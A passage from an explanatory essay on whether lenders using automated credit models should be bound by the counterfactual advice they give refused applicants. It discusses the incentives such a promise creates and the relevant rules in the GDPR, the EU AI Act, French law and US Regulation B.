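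Telling an applicant that the model has changed does not restore the time she has already spent following the old advice, and it does little for someone halfway through a two-year degree. The lender would also have to keep rejected applicants' records for longer to know whom to warn, and if it refits the model every few months, it might have to warn the same person several times. Even so, giving notice and stating realistic odds that the advice will still work cost the lender far less than lending at a loss. It is hard to justify giving a precise figure such as $3,000 without doing at least one of these.

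### How a promise changes the advice

A lender that must honour its advice has a financial reason to give advice that improves people's ability to repay. Suppose it could recommend either of two changes to applicants who have a 70% chance of repaying. Moving money between accounts would raise their scores but not their chance of repaying, while paying down debt over a year would raise that chance to 90%. Without a promise, the lender could recommend the first change, notice the defaults, refit its model and refuse everyone who followed the advice later. If it had promised to honour the advice, it would have to lend to those later applicants too and would lose an average of $1,100 on each, whereas it would earn $300 on each person who paid down debt.

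A lender can more safely promise to honour its advice when that advice focuses on improvement. If it recommends only actions that leave people with at least an 86% chance of repaying, and its estimates are right, it can expect to at least break even on the people who carry them out. The lender still needs causal knowledge to make those estimates, but it now has a reason to pay for that knowledge.

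The promise also needs terms about what people do, not just about their recorded features. An applicant who borrows $3,000 from her brother has the savings the lender asked for. If the lender has promised a loan to anyone who reaches (5, 5), it owes her one. The terms could require evidence that applicants saved the money from their income, which is closer to the change the lender believes makes people safer borrowers.

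But the lender can also protect itself in ways that hurt applicants. It could ask for a larger change, as robust recourse does, so that a refitted model is less likely to rate people who followed the advice as bad risks. Since the lender pays only when someone completes the advice, it could also make generous promises on terms that almost nobody can meet. Or it could stop giving advice. A regulator that made promises compulsory would have to track how many people receive advice, how many follow it, and how many promises lenders keep.

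### What European law requires

European law does not make the lender's advice binding. Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bear on automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described it as the governing rule in October 2026. An organisation may make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract or the person has given explicit consent. In those two cases, it must let the person request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

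The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the company must show the protected information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

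The Court added that the Austrian court hearing the case could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation of the refusal she has already received. According to the Court, the main purpose of the information is to help people express their views on an automated decision and contest it. The judgment requires explanations to be faithful, but it does not address whether advice stays valid for people who act on it and apply again.

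The case also shows why it may be unclear who could promise to honour such advice. Dun & Bradstreet calculated the score, but the phone operator refused the contract. Even if Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman what would raise her score and left its model unchanged, the operator could still have raised the minimum score it required.

According to Wachter and colleagues, the GDPR does not directly address explanations as guidance for future decisions. They cite official guidelines which suggest that tips on lowering insurance premiums could be useful to customers, but this suggestion does not oblige an insurer to give such tips or stand by them. The GDPR provides a right to compensation, and the Court mentions it among the rights that access to one's data helps to protect. An applicant who wasted a year because her lender's explanation was false from the start might have a claim. If the explanation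 was true until the lender retrained its model, it is hard to see which GDPR duty the lender has broken.

The returning applicant still has some rights, because her second refusal is a new decision. If it was fully automated, she can ask for another explanation, contest the refusal and show the lender its earlier letter. Whether this helps may depend on how the lender reconsiders her case. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities:

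- A person decides without using the algorithm.
- A person decides after considering the algorithm's assessment.
- A person checks the data and the processing, and the algorithm decides again.
- The algorithm decides again without human involvement.

They could not tell which of these the GDPR requires. A person making the decision could give weight to the letter, whereas the retrained model would return 9.5 again. But a new decision made by a person is no longer solely automated, so the applicant loses the protections of Article 22 against it.

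La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026) reports a similar right in France, where people refused credit after an automated analysis have been able to ask for an explanation and a human review since 20 November 2026. This right also concerns a refusal that has already happened. A reviewer could take an earlier letter into account, but the right to a review does not entitle the applicant to the loan.

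Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system, so it can apply even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Like the GDPR's rules, Article 86 applies to a decision already made and does not protect someone who later relies on the explanation.

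This right applies from 2 August 2026, according to the version of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, does not postpone that article, but it postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also explains. Article 86 therefore seems to be in force already but to have no practical effect on lending until those rules apply. This is an inference from the dates, and a court could read them differently.

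Many existing credit models may remain exempt from Article 86 even after December 2027. The amended Act generally covers systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A lender might argue that refitting the same type of model on newer data leaves its design unchanged, even though the refit can reverse the decision about a particular applicant.

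### What American law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, as Barocas and colleagues quote it, a lender "must disclose the actual reasons for denial" and may not leave out any principal reason. Telling an applicant only that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. The usual limit of four reasons is strict under the Fair Credit Reporting Act but not under Regulation B. Notice requirements also cover some people who get a loan at a worse interest rate or lose a job because of their credit record.

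These notices explain a decision the lender has already made. If the applicant reapplies and the lender refuses her again, it must give her the reasons for the new refusal. The notice rules that Barocas and colleagues describe do not require the lender to approve her because she addressed the earlier reasons, or to compensate her for trying.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has issued guidance on how these duties apply to AI credit models. Anyone relying on it should check that it is still in force. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on the guidance.

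If lawmakers added a duty to honour advice but left the notice rules as they are, lenders could easily avoid it by giving vaguer reasons. A lender that tells an applicant she needs $3,000 more in savings would have to lend to her when she has it, but one that gives only "insufficient savings" as the reason would comply with the notice rules without committing itself to lend.
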